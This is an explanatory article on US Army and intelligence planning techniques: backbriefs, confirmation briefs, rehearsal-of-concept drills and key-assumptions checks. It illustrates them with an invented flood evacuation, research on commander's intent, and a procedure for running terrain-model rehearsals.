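# Rehearsal Drills and Key-Assumptions Checks in Military and Intelligence Planning

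## What the four techniques are and which errors each is meant to find

Rehearsal drills and key-assumptions checks are ways to find faults in a plan or judgment before anyone acts on it. In a rehearsal drill, the leaders who will carry out an operation walk through it on a map or a model of the ground. In a key-assumptions check, planners or analysts write down what must be true for their plan to work or their forecast to hold, then test each assumption. Military staffs and intelligence analysts also use the backbrief, in which a subordinate explains how he or she intends to carry out an order, and the murder board, a panel that attacks the plan. Each technique suits a different kind of fault and a different stage of planning.

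### From mission to action

The US Army plans in seven steps, described in its 1997 field manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, and in *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders from the Center for Army Lessons Learned. A headquarters receives a mission. Its staff analyzes the mission, drafts several ways of carrying it out, called courses of action, plays each one through, and compares the results. The commander then chooses one, and the staff writes it up as an order.

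Each subordinate commander then studies the order, plans for his or her own unit and issues an order in turn. *Rehearsal Scripts*, an appendix to a late-1990s Army lessons-learned newsletter, warns headquarters to leave time for this before rehearsing together, because subordinates often discover problems in the parent order while working out their own.

The rules for all this are now in Field Manual 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*. The Army revived that manual number in May 2022, ten years after rescinding its predecessor, and moved the planning process into it from Field Manual 6-0 (Stenson, *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, 2022). The latest edition appears to date from November 2024.

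Three terms recur throughout. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, to which the Army usually adds a few key tasks. *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* (Fawley, 2025) gives an example in which the purpose is to buy time for another unit to set up its defense around a provincial capital. A company commander who knows this purpose can still work toward it after losing a hill she was supposed to hold. A decision point is a time or event at which a named person must choose whether to continue the plan or change it. A branch is the alternative the staff has prepared for that moment in case stated conditions arise.

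### Facts and assumptions

During mission analysis, the staff also separates what it knows from what it assumes. In US joint doctrine, which governs operations involving more than one service, a fact is information known to be true, and an assumption is a statement that planners treat as true although nobody has established it. For example, a friendly battalion's location is a fact if it was confirmed this morning, but the staff can only assume that the battalion will still have fuel on Thursday, however likely that is.

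Planners need assumptions because plans concern the future. Under joint doctrine, an assumption should be realistic and necessary for planning to continue. These criteria are apparently hard to apply. According to Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, joint planning groups lose hours at this step because their members disagree about what facts and assumptions are for and which ones matter to the commander.

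In the 2015 handbook, identifying facts and assumptions is the sixth of eighteen tasks in mission analysis, so the staff does it before drafting any courses of action. Errors made here carry into every later step. The Center for Army Lessons Learned cautions that early errors grow more troublesome as planning goes on, and tells staffs to keep re-evaluating their mission analysis as new information comes in.

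### The four techniques and their places in the sequence

In a backbrief, a subordinate tells the commander how he or she intends to carry out an order. It is easy to confuse with a confirmation brief, in which the subordinate restates the order immediately after receiving it. A subordinate can restate an order accurately and still misunderstand it, but a backbrief is more likely to reveal the misunderstanding because the plan shows how he or she interpreted the order.

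In a rehearsal-of-concept (ROC) drill, leaders gather around a map or terrain model and go through the operation in chronological order, each acting out their unit's part. The main form in Army doctrine is the combined arms rehearsal. According to a U.S. Army article, which equates ROC drills with terrain-model rehearsals, they are popular because they produce a good deal of understanding with moderate time and resources.

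A murder board is a panel that questions a plan, or the person presenting it, as harshly as it can before the real decision or the real audience. The harsh questioning is meant to expose flaws before the enemy does, even if this embarrasses the planner.

A key-assumptions check comes from intelligence analysis rather than staff procedure. Analysts or planners list the premises behind a judgment or plan, including those that seem too obvious to mention, and ask what supports each one and what would follow if it were false.

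Army doctrine sets when the two rehearsals take place. The timing of the other two techniques is more flexible, but they are most useful while the commander can still choose a different plan, which suggests the arrangement below.

| Stage of planning | What happens | Technique that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | The staff identifies tasks, limits, facts and assumptions | Key-assumptions check |
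| Development, analysis and comparison of courses of action | The staff drafts options, wargames them and compares them | Key-assumptions check on the leading option, then a murder board |
| Approval and order | The commander chooses and the staff issues the order | Confirmation brief, as soon as the order is out |
| Subordinate planning | Each unit makes its own plan | Backbrief |
| Preparation | Units have issued their own orders and get ready | ROC drill |

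### Four errors in one small plan

Planners can reasonably expect these techniques to find four kinds of error: a subordinate misunderstands the order, two units' actions conflict in time or place, the plan rests on a false premise, or somebody reports a fault and nobody acts on it.

An invented case shows how all four can appear in the same plan. A battalion must evacuate 400 people from a town over a single bridge as a river rises. Forecasters expect the water to cover the road at 1800. The battalion has ten trucks waiting in the town, each with room for twenty people, and a truck needs two hours to drive out, unload and return with a second load. One lift of 200 people crosses at 1400 and another at 1600, which leaves two hours to spare. The order tells one company to secure the bridge, an engineer platoon to clear debris from it, and a transport company to drive the trucks.

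A battalion commander orders a company commander to secure a bridge. He wants a guard there to keep the traffic moving, but she takes "secure" to mean that no vehicle crosses without a search, and she allows six minutes for each truck. A confirmation brief might well miss this difference, since she would say that her task is to secure the bridge and he would nod. In a backbrief she would have to describe the checkpoint, so he could catch the error.

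The engineers, meanwhile, plan to close the bridge from 1300 to 1500 while they work. Their plan and the transport company's are each sound alone, but the two conflict. A ROC drill shows the conflict physically, because at 1400 the engineer and the transport commander are both standing on the bridge on the map, during the hours the engineers plan to close it.

The forecast that the river will reach the road at 1800 is also wrong. The operator of an upstream dam has started releasing water since the forecast was made, and the river will reach the road at 1530. Neither a backbrief nor a drill is likely to reveal the error, because everyone taking part accepts the 1800 forecast and plans around it. In a key-assumptions check, the planners would list the forecast as an assumption and ask when it was made and what could bring the water sooner. A murder board also has a fair chance of finding the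 error, if one of its members asks why the plan needs a second lift.

A liaison officer told the staff about the dam two days ago, and the remark is in the minutes. But no one was assigned to go back to the forecasters, so the plan stayed as it was. Unlike with the other errors, the staff already has the information, and none of the four techniques is really designed to catch this. A murder board comes closest, provided its members ask what happened to earlier objections. The better remedy is to make a named person responsible for acting on the finding at a set time. The battalion could set a decision point at noon, when the operations officer reads a river gauge upstream. If the water has passed a stated height, the officer would order a branch plan in which borrowed buses bring everybody out in one lift as soon as the bridge is clear.

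The errors also compound. With the bridge closed until 1500 and a search every six minutes, five trucks carrying 100 people have crossed when the water arrives. If a backbrief removes the searches and a drill moves the engineers' work to the morning, the whole first lift leaves at 1400 and 200 people get out. The other 200 are still in the town. More rehearsal will not get them out, because the remaining error is in the plan's premise, not in how well the units understand or time their parts.

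### Five types of rehearsal

For some years the Army had no consistent way of classifying rehearsals. In 1991 *Types of Rehearsals*, part of an Army lessons-learned newsletter, listed three kinds (backbrief, reduced force and full force). The following year one field manual listed six types and another described three "levels". *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, a chapter in the later newsletter, points out that the 1992 manuals confused the purpose of a rehearsal with the means of holding it, such as a sketch map or a terrain model.

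The manual of May 1997 settled the matter by separating the two. It defined a rehearsal's type by its purpose and its place in the planning timeline, and it listed five:

- In the confirmation brief, a subordinate leader tells the commander, right after receiving an order, how he or she understands the intent, the unit's own task and purpose, and its relation to the missions of other units.
- In the backbrief, the subordinate explains how he or she intends to accomplish the mission. It takes place during planning, early enough for the commander to clarify the intent and to notice problems in his or her own concept as well as in the subordinate's.
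- The combined arms rehearsal follows once subordinate units have issued their orders. It checks that their plans fit together and that, taken jointly, they achieve what the higher commander wants.
- The support rehearsal covers one function or a few, such as artillery fire or supply, and brings that function into line with the plan of maneuver. Units hold it at any stage.
- The battle drill rehearsal, also called a standard operating procedure rehearsal, practices a fixed routine. Platoons and squads use it most, though the routine may be as undramatic as a shift change in a command post.

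Rehearsals also differ in technique, which is separate from type. Techniques range from a full dress rehearsal, with every soldier and vehicle, through reduced-force, terrain-model, sketch-map and map rehearsals, to a rehearsal over the radio. A full dress rehearsal gives the most detailed understanding and takes the most time. The ROC drill is usually a combined arms rehearsal by type and a terrain-model or map rehearsal by technique.

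One type of rehearsal does not replace another, even when time is short, but many units have acted as though it could. According to the 1991 newsletter, 38 percent of task forces at the Army's combat training centers held backbriefs and no other rehearsal. In the flood plan, a battalion that held only backbriefs would have learned about the checkpoint but probably not about the closed bridge.

### Rehearsals and wargames

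A wargame looks a lot like a ROC drill, with officers moving markers across a map while somebody speaks for the enemy. But staffs wargame a course of action before the commander has chosen it, and can alter or drop it if it fails, whereas they rehearse a plan the commander has already approved. *Rehearsals*, a chapter of an online handbook for aircrews, says the commander must not let a rehearsal turn into a wargame, and that participants may refine the plan but should not develop a new one.

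The rule makes sense because, by the time of a combined arms rehearsal, every subordinate unit has issued its own orders, and a large change would force all of them to start again with little time left. But someone who notices at the rehearsal that the plan rests on a false premise will raise it when it is least welcome, and may be told, correctly, that the meeting is not for that. This seems a strong argument for testing assumptions earlier.

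Practice doesn't always match the rule. Fawley describes the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which holds more than 24 combined arms rehearsals a year. Its intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and judges both sides' losses after each exchange. The regiment also uses the rehearsal to make up for orders it wrote in a hurry, and its commander makes decisions on the spot when the walk-through requires them. So a rehearsal can include an opponent without becoming a wargame, and when planning time is very short, some of the planning gets done in the rehearsal.

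### MacEachin and linchpin analysis

The key-assumptions check owes much to a failure of warning before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Davis (2002) recounts in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* that for a year before the invasion, US intelligence analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war in the near term. They based this judgment on the assumption that Iraq needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran. Nearly everyone held that assumption, so analysts rarely examined it, and they did not say how heavily their conclusion depended on it.

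Douglas MacEachin became the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, the head of its analysts, in 1993 and held the post until 1995 or 1996 (Davis gives both dates). He thought that analysts were competing to control the bottom-line prediction, in what he called a "predictions sweepstake", when they should have been showing what the prediction was based on. He read the directorate's published papers and concluded that about a third of those meant to help policymakers contained no discernible argument for their judgments, and another third contained poor arguments. Davis describes this in his introduction to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a CIA book on how the mind handles incomplete evidence.

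MacEachin's remedy was "linchpin analysis". The analyst first identifies the drivers, which are the factors most likely to decide how a situation turns out. The analyst then states the linchpins, which are the assumptions about those drivers on which the argument depends, and tells the reader where the evidence for any of them is thin or missing. For warning purposes, the analyst also lists triggers, which are plausible developments that could invalidate a linchpin, and signposts, which are early signs that the judgment needs revising. In the case of Kuwait, the method would have required analysts to state "Iraq must recover first" as a linchpin and give their evidence for it, though they might still not have doubted it.

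In his foreword to Heuer's book, MacEachin described how experts can build a logically valid forecast on plausible premises, and almost everyone agrees with it, but it is wrong because one premise is wrong. Often, information that should have cast doubt on that premise was already available. He did not think more expertise would prevent this error, since experts make it too and their confidence can make the result worse.

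The CIA took the method up quickly. MacEachin ordered workshops for managers, and nearly all the directorate's managers and analysts attended a new course on the standards in 1996 and 1997. By 2002 Davis could call testing key assumptions the established doctrine for CIA analysis, though he added that doctrine does not always determine what analysts do. In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons, as its new government had promised in its election campaign, and the CIA failed to foresee it. In separate official reviews, Admiral David Jeremiah and the CIA's inspector general repeated MacEachin's complaint that analysts and their managers were not paying enough attention to testing assumptions. The inspector general partly blamed the pressure on analysts to be quick, brief and decisive.

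## Backbriefs: checking that subordinates understood the order

A plan with sound premises can still fail if the people carrying it out understand it differently from the commander who ordered it. The US Army checks for such misunderstandings with a confirmation brief minutes after the order, and again with a backbrief once each subordinate has made a plan.

The terms "confirmation brief" and "backbrief" have never had fully settled meanings. In 1991 the Army newsletter chapter *Types of Rehearsals* called both kinds of brief backbriefs. Marines use "confirmation brief" more broadly than soldiers do. In *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a page of Marine Corps University course material, it also covers how subordinates intend to accomplish the mission, which an Army commander would hear later, in the backbrief. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) distinguishes the two by timing, with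 the backbrief coming after subordinate leaders have had a chance to complete their plans. An officer working with another service should probably ask which of the two the commander wants.

### The confirmation brief

After the commander gives the order, the subordinates stay, and each goes to the map in turn to give a backbrief while the others listen. A few minutes each should be enough, according to Chief Executive's *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said Until You Tell Me*, a retired general's account of the practice for business readers. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations* suggests saving time by having a sergeant draw several sketch maps while the commander is still giving the order.

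In a backbrief, subordinates explain the commander's intent, their own task and purpose, and how their mission relates to everyone else's. The 1991 newsletter recommends that they also name the critical tasks and the implied tasks, which the order does not mention but the mission requires. For example, a platoon told to guard the far end of a bridge has the implied task of getting across. Nobody, including supply officers, should leave until they can do all this. The newsletter also recommends backbriefs when a new commander or staff officer arrives and when people are tired.

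The commander listens for gaps in understanding. A subordinate who states the task easily but hesitates over the purpose may have written down the task and missed the purpose. If two subordinates give different times for the same event, one of them is wrong or the order was unclear. Implied tasks are especially informative because the subordinate has to work them out.

Repeating an order's words is weak evidence of understanding, since anyone with notes can do it. It works when a pilot reads an altitude back to an air traffic controller, because the number is nearly the whole instruction and the controller can hear if it is wrong. But an order to "secure" a bridge or "delay" an enemy leaves most of its content unstated, and two officers can use the same word for years without discovering that they mean different things by it.

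### The backbrief

In a backbrief, subordinates return with a plan and explain what their units will do from the start of the mission to the end. In a battalion, they brief the commander or the operations officer, ideally at a spot overlooking the ground where they will operate. Subordinates can brief one after another with everyone present, so they can notice where their plans conflict.

The commander mainly wants to know whether the subordinate's plan, carried out exactly as described, would achieve the purpose. It helps to hear the plan before the subordinate issues an order, because a correction then takes one person about an hour and doesn't force a whole company to replan. Commanders further down the chain can use the same check. For instance, a company commander can have the company's artillery officer backbrief the plan for supporting fire before the company's order goes out.

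Sometimes the commander's order is at fault. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 statements of commander's intent, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. One brigade commander at the National Training Center, the Army's desert training area in California, took pride in writing clear statements, but the one he wrote there mostly told each unit how to do its job, which left his subordinates little room to adapt. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, he was somewhat frustrated, but he told the officer which job came first and that another task force could not get through unless it was done right. His answer, which he gave only because a subordinate asked, was arguably a better statement of intent than the written one.

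The same loss can happen inside a headquarters, when the officers who wrote a plan hand it to those who will refine or run it. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, reports that in division exercises the planners typically just drop digital files in a folder. He recommends a face-to-face briefing at a map, which can take fifteen minutes. The receiving team has not spent days looking at the same problem, so it asks questions that the planners no longer think of.

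### An exchange that exposes a misreading

Suppose the commander of the battalion evacuating the flooded town also orders a platoon's lieutenant to block the river road at a crossroads from noon, to keep private cars out of the trucks' way. The trucks will drive out of town along Main Street, through the crossroads and over the bridge.

The lieutenant makes no mistakes in the confirmation brief. He says, "I block the river road at the crossroads from noon. The purpose is to keep private cars out of the trucks' way. The first trucks come through at 1400." If the commander asked whether he understood the purpose, he would sincerely say yes.

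Two hours later he gives his backbrief. He will park two vehicles across the river road, stop each car and have the driver wait at the roadside until the trucks have gone. This is still a block, at the right place and time. The commander asks, "It's 1345 and you've stopped forty cars. Show me where they are." The lieutenant points to Main Street on the map. The river road is narrow, with a ditch on either side, so he had meant to wave the cars around the corner, where there is room to park.

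The subordinate could not answer from memory because the order did not contain the answer. He had to think his plan through to a particular minute and describe what would be there. After that, he could easily fix the problem by moving the block a mile up the river road, to a junction where drivers can turn around.

### Shattuck's study of commander's intent

In 2000, Lawrence Shattuck, an Army lieutenant colonel who taught at West Point, published a study of how often subordinates misread intent when they have a full order and time to study it. The study involved four active-duty battalions: two armored, one mechanized infantry and one ground cavalry squadron.

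Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. They believed the exercise was practice in developing orders.

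An investigator then read the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies were unable to complete their missions but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had completed their missions with little trouble and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander's statement of intent gave enough information to deal with both situations. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do, the company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commanders judged how closely the answers matched.

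Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, for a total of 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17, or 53 percent. Shattuck thought this count was generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had misinterpreted the available information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In three more, the decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, but the battalion commander counted it as a match because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, 11 of the 32 episodes match, or 34 percent.

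The lower figure may slightly understate how well subordinates understood the order. Intent is supposed to leave room for solutions that the commander did not think of, so a different decision isn't always a misunderstanding. Not all the failures were about intent, either. One company commander chose to reposition his unit when there was no time, and the enemy would have hit it in the flank as it moved. A few would not act without more information. Others kept to their assigned mission after a major event nearby had put the larger purpose at risk. Some misunderstandings arose because battalion and company commanders disagreed about what doctrinal terms meant.

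The company commanders who matched their commander's intent tended to start by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighboring units. Those who failed generally did not mention the intent statement. Time spent working for the same battalion commander, which ranged from one week to 21 months, made no visible difference, although a modest effect could easily go unnoticed among sixteen people.

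All sixteen company commanders had briefed their plans back before the situation reports arrived, so backbriefs did not prevent the mismatches. But every battalion used them, so these figures cannot show whether the results would have been worse without them. Both reports also described events that the plan did not account for. A company commander could explain a good plan to the battalion commander's satisfaction and still not know what the battalion commander would want if the plan failed.

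### Asking "what if"

This suggests that a backbrief should go beyond the plan. Shattuck proposed a training exercise along these lines. The unit's second-in-command writes three to five situation reports in which the mission is blocked or succeeds early. The commander reasons aloud on videotape about what each subordinate should do, each subordinate does the same separately, and they watch the tapes together. The second-in-command looks for differences in reasoning even where the decisions agree, which would reveal the coincidental matches that the battalion commanders in the study had counted as successes.

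*Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) reports a test of a simpler version that fits on a folded card in a cargo pocket. The leader describes a situation, changes it with a "what if" question, and asks subordinates what they would do and why. In interviews, the researchers noticed that many company commanders tended to ask one "what if" after another without discussing in enough depth why an answer did or did not fit their intent.

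The trial involved 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Some teams had members from the same unit, while others were groups of captains on a course, with one picked at random to act as company commander. After about 25 minutes of training, each team discussed a tactical scenario and a social one for 45 to 75 minutes. Before and after, the soldiers filled in a questionnaire that measured how closely subordinates' answers matched the leader's. Their answers matched more closely afterward, by a statistically significant amount, and 70 percent of participants reported learning something about the leader's intent.

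This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. The study had no comparison group, so an hour of ordinary conversation, or seeing the questionnaire a second time, might have produced the same gain. Orvis and colleagues devised their own measure of agreement, which used what people wrote on a form, whereas Shattuck had looked at decisions. The leaders also varied a good deal in how well they ran the discussion. Participants rated their own learning at an average of 3.48 on a five-point scale, not far above neutral.

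In medicine, "teach-back" means asking patients to explain in their own words how they will, for example, take a drug at home. This resembles a backbrief more than a pilot's read-back does, because the patient has to describe an action. But the nurse already knows the correct dose and can check the patient's explanation against it. A commander hearing a backbrief may have no correct plan to compare it with, and has to judge whether an unfamiliar one would work against an opponent. So even a high success rate for teach-back on a hospital ward would be little evidence of how often backbriefs catch misread intent.

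### When the backbrief is the only rehearsal

Backbriefs need fewer resources than any other rehearsal, and when time is short they are often the only option. This is probably part of the reason that 38 percent of task forces in the 1991 newsletter held no other kind. The newsletter does not give the number of task forces or the counting method, so the figure is best treated as a rough indication. It also says that many commanders did not realize a backbrief was a type of rehearsal, to be used together with others.

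Those units were likely to miss conflicts like the closed bridge in the flood plan, particularly if each subordinate briefed the commander alone. They also could not easily tell whether all the tasks together would achieve the purpose.

They also had no practice in changing the plan. The Center for Army Lessons Learned lists such practice among the requirements for all rehearsals, along with carrying out the tasks and making sure they achieve their purposes. A lieutenant can tell the commander that the platoon will switch to the other route if the river rises, but nobody may notice that the soldier watching the river has no radio until the staff walks through the operation in time order.

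In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, units got in each other's way even though everyone understood the goal. General Moshe Dayan described giving a commander a target at the Suez Canal, a line of advance and 48 hours to get there. Those orders would have been easy to brief back correctly. But the brigade commanders had so much independence that they failed to coordinate their movements, and once a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed too much improvisation and a lack of strong central control.

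Units still relied on backbriefs after the 1991 warning. In early fiscal year 1999, the Center for Army Lessons Learned observed that many brigade rehearsals for artillery support were "nothing more than a backbrief" or a continuation of the wargame. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment now takes a small precaution against this. According to Fawley, one assistant operations officer announces the starting positions of all friendly units, so the commanders can start moving across the map without each briefing their own position first.

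## How to run a rehearsal-of-concept drill

A commander can use a ROC drill to find out whether plans that passed their backbriefs also fit together. The procedure below comes mainly from *Brigade Rehearsals*, a 1993 National Training Center guide by Barnes, Henne and Antal. They wrote it for a brigade, which has several battalions and a few thousand soldiers. Later American and Australian practice differs in some details.

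### Getting ready

*ROC Drills*, Birch and Kirby's paper from the Australian Army's Combat Training Centre, puts the drill at the same point as the US Army does, after subordinates have issued their own orders. By then the staff needs a synchronization matrix, which is a table showing what each unit does and when, with time across the top and units down the side. It also needs a list of decision points, with the conditions for each.

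The staff should set the time of the drill early and put it in the order. Barnes and colleagues want subordinates to have at least a third of the available time to plan before the drill, and they warn brigades against choosing a time just for their own convenience.

Suppose a brigade issues its order at 0600 on Wednesday for an attack at 0600 on Thursday. A third of 24 hours is eight, so the drill could start at 1400 and end by 1600. If the sun sets at 1800, the platoons have two hours of daylight for their own rehearsals. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations* advises headquarters to save daylight for those rehearsals. The brigade could instead meet after dark, around a map in a tent, but any changes would reach the platoons late in the evening. The earlier time is probably better for a complicated plan, which is likely to need more changes.

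Units can rehearse from the brigade down, which is easier to schedule, or from the platoons up. Starting with the platoons takes longer, but battalion commanders will have practiced their part before the brigade's drill and can describe it more accurately.

The model can fit on a table, though leaders get a better sense of distance from one they can walk on. The builders first choose a scale. At one step per kilometer, an area ten kilometers by six becomes a model ten steps by six. They lay string for the map's grid lines, so that hills and roads end up in the right places, then mark north and label every hill and objective. Barnes and colleagues suggest keeping a kit with a tape measure, colored yarn, index cards and spray paint, and training two people to build models, with four alternates. The site has to be hidden from the enemy and far enough from any generator for people to hear each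 other. Ideally, it also overlooks the real ground.

### Who does what

The commander is in charge of the drill, but the executive officer, the second-in-command who manages the staff, runs it because he or she will also coordinate the real battle. As director, the executive officer calls out the time, uses the synchronization matrix as a script, and warns the commander when a decision is approaching. The director also speaks for any absent staff section. In the Australian version, the chief of staff fills this role.

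The intelligence officer plays the enemy, who should be determined but not unbeatable. In Fawley's account of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, this officer speaks in the first person as a named enemy colonel, lists the companies he commands and announces where he will attack. An officer from the plans section records every change.

Each subordinate commander plays his or her own unit. The commander stands where the unit would be, moves when it would move, and gives the reports he or she expects to give during the operation. Birch and Kirby would like commanders from two levels down to attend, so a battalion's drill would include its platoon leaders.

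With that many people around the model, the speaking order matters. When the enemy moves in an 11th Armored Cavalry drill, whoever would see it speaks first, such as a scout or a drone operator. Those responsible for artillery, aircraft, obstacles and air defense speak next, and the ground force speaks last. This is roughly the order in which they would affect the enemy. Anyone with no part in the event stays silent.

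The regiment also has a smaller version of the drill for units already in contact with the enemy. Only the commanders, the operations and artillery officers, and the intelligence section have to attend, and they may meet in a garage or a dry riverbed.

### Walking through the base plan

The 1993 guide lists seventeen steps. With later additions, they come down to these:

1. The director starts on time, calls the roll, explains the markers and states the ground rules.
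2. An officer points out the main features on the model, on the map and, if it is visible, on the real ground.
3. The operations officer reads out the mission and the commander's intent. In the 11th Armored Cavalry, the commander also walks across the model and describes how he or she expects the fight to go.
4. The staff places enemy and friendly markers where the units will be at the starting time of the rehearsal, usually an hour before the attack.
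5. The director announces the time and the first event. In an attack the friendly force acts first, and in a defense the enemy does. Each leader involved moves on the model and says what his or her unit is doing.
6. The director moves the clock forward by a fixed step, initially 15 minutes, and the leaders act again. They continue until the force reaches the end state in the commander's intent.
7. When two plans conflict, the leaders concerned try to settle it immediately, and the recorder writes down what they agree. Minor disagreements can wait until after the drill.
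8. The group returns to each decision point and plays the branch.
9. The recorder reads back the changes and says when the written version will follow.

Barnes and colleagues treat every change made at the model as a spoken order, and the operations officer later compiles these into a written one. Birch and Kirby add a review, in which the commander approves or rejects each proposed change before it goes into the order. If a change depends on missing information, the commander sets a deadline for getting it. Adding the review takes longer, but the commander can then notice if a change made for one unit at the start of the drill has upset another unit's plan later on.

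### A fifteen-minute gap

Suppose a brigade attacks at 0600 and has to cross a minefield. Engineers will clear a lane while artillery fires smoke shells to hide them, and then a main force of forty vehicles will drive through.

Each leader has a sensible plan. The engineer has studied the minefield and needs until 0645 to open the lane. The artillery officer will start the smoke at 0610, when the engineers reach the first mines, and stop it at 0630, when the main force arrives, because the drivers have to see the lane markers. The main force's commander has timed the half-hour drive to arrive just as the smoke clears, and he and the artillery officer have confirmed that their times match. Any of the three leaders could give a faultless backbrief, even though two of them have wrongly assumed that the lane will be open by 0630.

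At the drill, they report the following:

| | 0600 | 0615 | 0630 | 0645 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Leave for the minefield | Clearing mines | Clearing mines | Lane open |
| Artillery | Firing at enemy positions | Smoke over the minefield | Smoke ends | Firing at enemy positions |
| Main force | Leaves its start point | On the road | Arrives at the minefield | Starts through the lane |

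Nobody notices a problem at 0600 or 0615. When the director calls 0630, the main force's commander walks up to the minefield and finds the engineer still in it. The engineer says, "I need another fifteen minutes." The artillery officer announces that the smoke has ended. The intelligence officer, speaking as the enemy commander, says he can see forty vehicles stopped in front of his guns.

The group could hold the main force behind a ridge until the lane is open. That would protect the vehicles, but the engineers would still be working in plain view for fifteen minutes. They need smoke from 0610 to 0645, 35 minutes instead of 20. This takes about three-quarters more smoke shells, and somebody has to deliver them before dawn. The supply officer needs to be at the model to say whether that is possible.

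The length of the time step limits what the drill can find. If the smoke ended at 0632 and the engineers finished at 0640, a group moving in 15-minute steps would see smoke at 0630 and an open lane at 0645, and might miss the eight minutes when the engineers worked without smoke. Shorter steps make sense around events that depend on each other.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *How to Master Wargaming* (2019) includes a vignette about a battalion at the National Training Center whose smoke plan failed because it assumed its lead company would reach a firing position quickly. The enemy was already there, and the company had to fight for the position. The mortars used half their ammunition helping, so some of the artillery had to take over other targets, which delayed the smoke by at least 40 minutes. The smoke was thinning out while the engineers were still at work. A walk-through of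 the schedule as written would not have revealed the problem, because the times were consistent as long as the enemy did not move.

### Returning to each decision point

For this reason, Barnes and colleagues continue the drill after the base plan reaches its end state. Everyone returns to where they stood at the first decision point. The director reads out the conditions for changing the plan, and the group assumes they have been met. They play the branch plan from there to the end state, then do the same for every other decision point.

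Assuming that the conditions for a branch have arisen saves time, since the group might otherwise argue about whether they ever would. It also makes the units start the branch from wherever the base plan has put them, which may be a bad place.

For example, the plan for the minefield might be for the main force to use a gap three miles to the south if the engineers have lost both their mine plows by 0615. This takes up one line in the order, but at 0615 the main force is halfway up the northern road and has to turn forty vehicles around. The ambulances, which were at the back, are now at the front. The artillery has started firing smoke in the north, and nobody has worked out whether it can reach the southern gap.

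The commander also has to learn about the plows in time. *Saber Junction 25* (Neal, 2026) describes a failure to alert the commander in time at a 2025 exercise in Germany, where Neal led a cavalry regiment. After 36 hours of preparing a defense, he reviewed the conditions for sending in the counterattack force with his staff, asked them to wake him if the decision came near, and lay down. Gunfire woke him, and at the operations center he found that his headquarters had committed the force half an hour earlier and that the enemy had broken through. He concluded that the signs his staff was watching for did not really support the decision. A rehearsal in which one officer reported the sign and another went to fetch Neal might have shown them how little time they had.

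Birch and Kirby play each branch when the group reaches its decision point. They record everyone's position first so the group can return to the base plan quickly. Playing the branches in this order avoids setting up the model again, but the drill may run out of time before the group reaches the end of the base plan. Barnes and colleagues' order seems safer for a group that doesn't know the plan well.

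In either version, a plan with three decision points has four endings to rehearse. Barnes and colleagues expect a proficient brigade to need one to two hours for the drill, and *Rehearsal Scripts* says there is usually too little time to rehearse the entire operation. If the base plan takes 45 minutes of a two-hour drill, three branches get 25 minutes each. When that isn't enough, the commander has to choose which branches to rehearse. A good candidate is the branch that gives units the least time to reach their new positions after the decision.

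### Choosing among six techniques

The drill described so far uses a terrain model. The Army's five other techniques differ in the resources they need, how easily the enemy can detect them, and what participants can learn from them.

| Technique | Time and cost | Secrecy | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dress, with every soldier and vehicle | Highest; needs a large secured area | Worst, because the whole force moves | How long tasks really take and whether equipment works |
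| Reduced force, with leaders on real or similar ground | Less, but needs the same area | Fewer vehicles to see, but about as much radio traffic | Whether a position has a view of its target |
| Terrain model | Moderate, mostly for building the model | Parked vehicles attract attention, and someone must destroy the model | Conflicts in time and place |
| Sketch map | Low; works almost anywhere | Similar, if held outdoors | The same conflicts, with less sense of the ground |
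| Map | Little preparation | Similar, if held outdoors | The same conflicts, at the scale used in the plan |
| Radio | Little preparation, but slow for units without practice | The enemy may listen | Whether radios work and people know what to report |

The 1993 guide treats the radio rehearsal as a last resort because people cannot see each other, but artillery units use it often because their work depends on calls for fire. By 2014, a "network" rehearsal had replaced it on the Army's list, according to Army Sustainment (2014).

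Leaders rehearsing around a model or a map can check whether their estimates agree, but not whether the estimates are right. Suppose the engineer says clearing the lane will take 45 minutes, and everyone plans around that figure. If it takes an hour, the plan will still have a fifteen-minute gap after the group fixes the one it found in the drill. Only the engineers can find this out, by clearing a practice lane with their own equipment. In the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Decisive Action Training Environment at the National Training Center, Volume IV* (2016), Major Jeffrey Barta, a trainer, argues for full dress rehearsals partly because they speed up artillery support and force units to complete their other preparations.

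A brigade rarely has time for a full dress rehearsal of everything, but it can combine techniques. Barnes and colleagues suggest that a brigade rehearse the whole attack on a terrain model, then take key leaders through the obstacle crossing, and finally rehearse artillery support over the radio. A small unit can also hold a full dress rehearsal as part of a larger unit's rehearsal. For instance, while the battalion's leaders practice the attack on similar ground, the company that has to open the lane can rehearse with every soldier.

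### How drills go wrong

American trainers have complained about rehearsals for decades. *Needs Emphasis Trends*, a list of recurring faults at the National Training Center, has two observations about rehearsals for the second half of fiscal year 1997 and eighteen for the second half of 1999. The increase doesn't show that rehearsals got worse, because seven of the eighteen repeat earlier observations and trainers wrote the list to record faults. The same few faults still appear in reports from 2025 and 2026.

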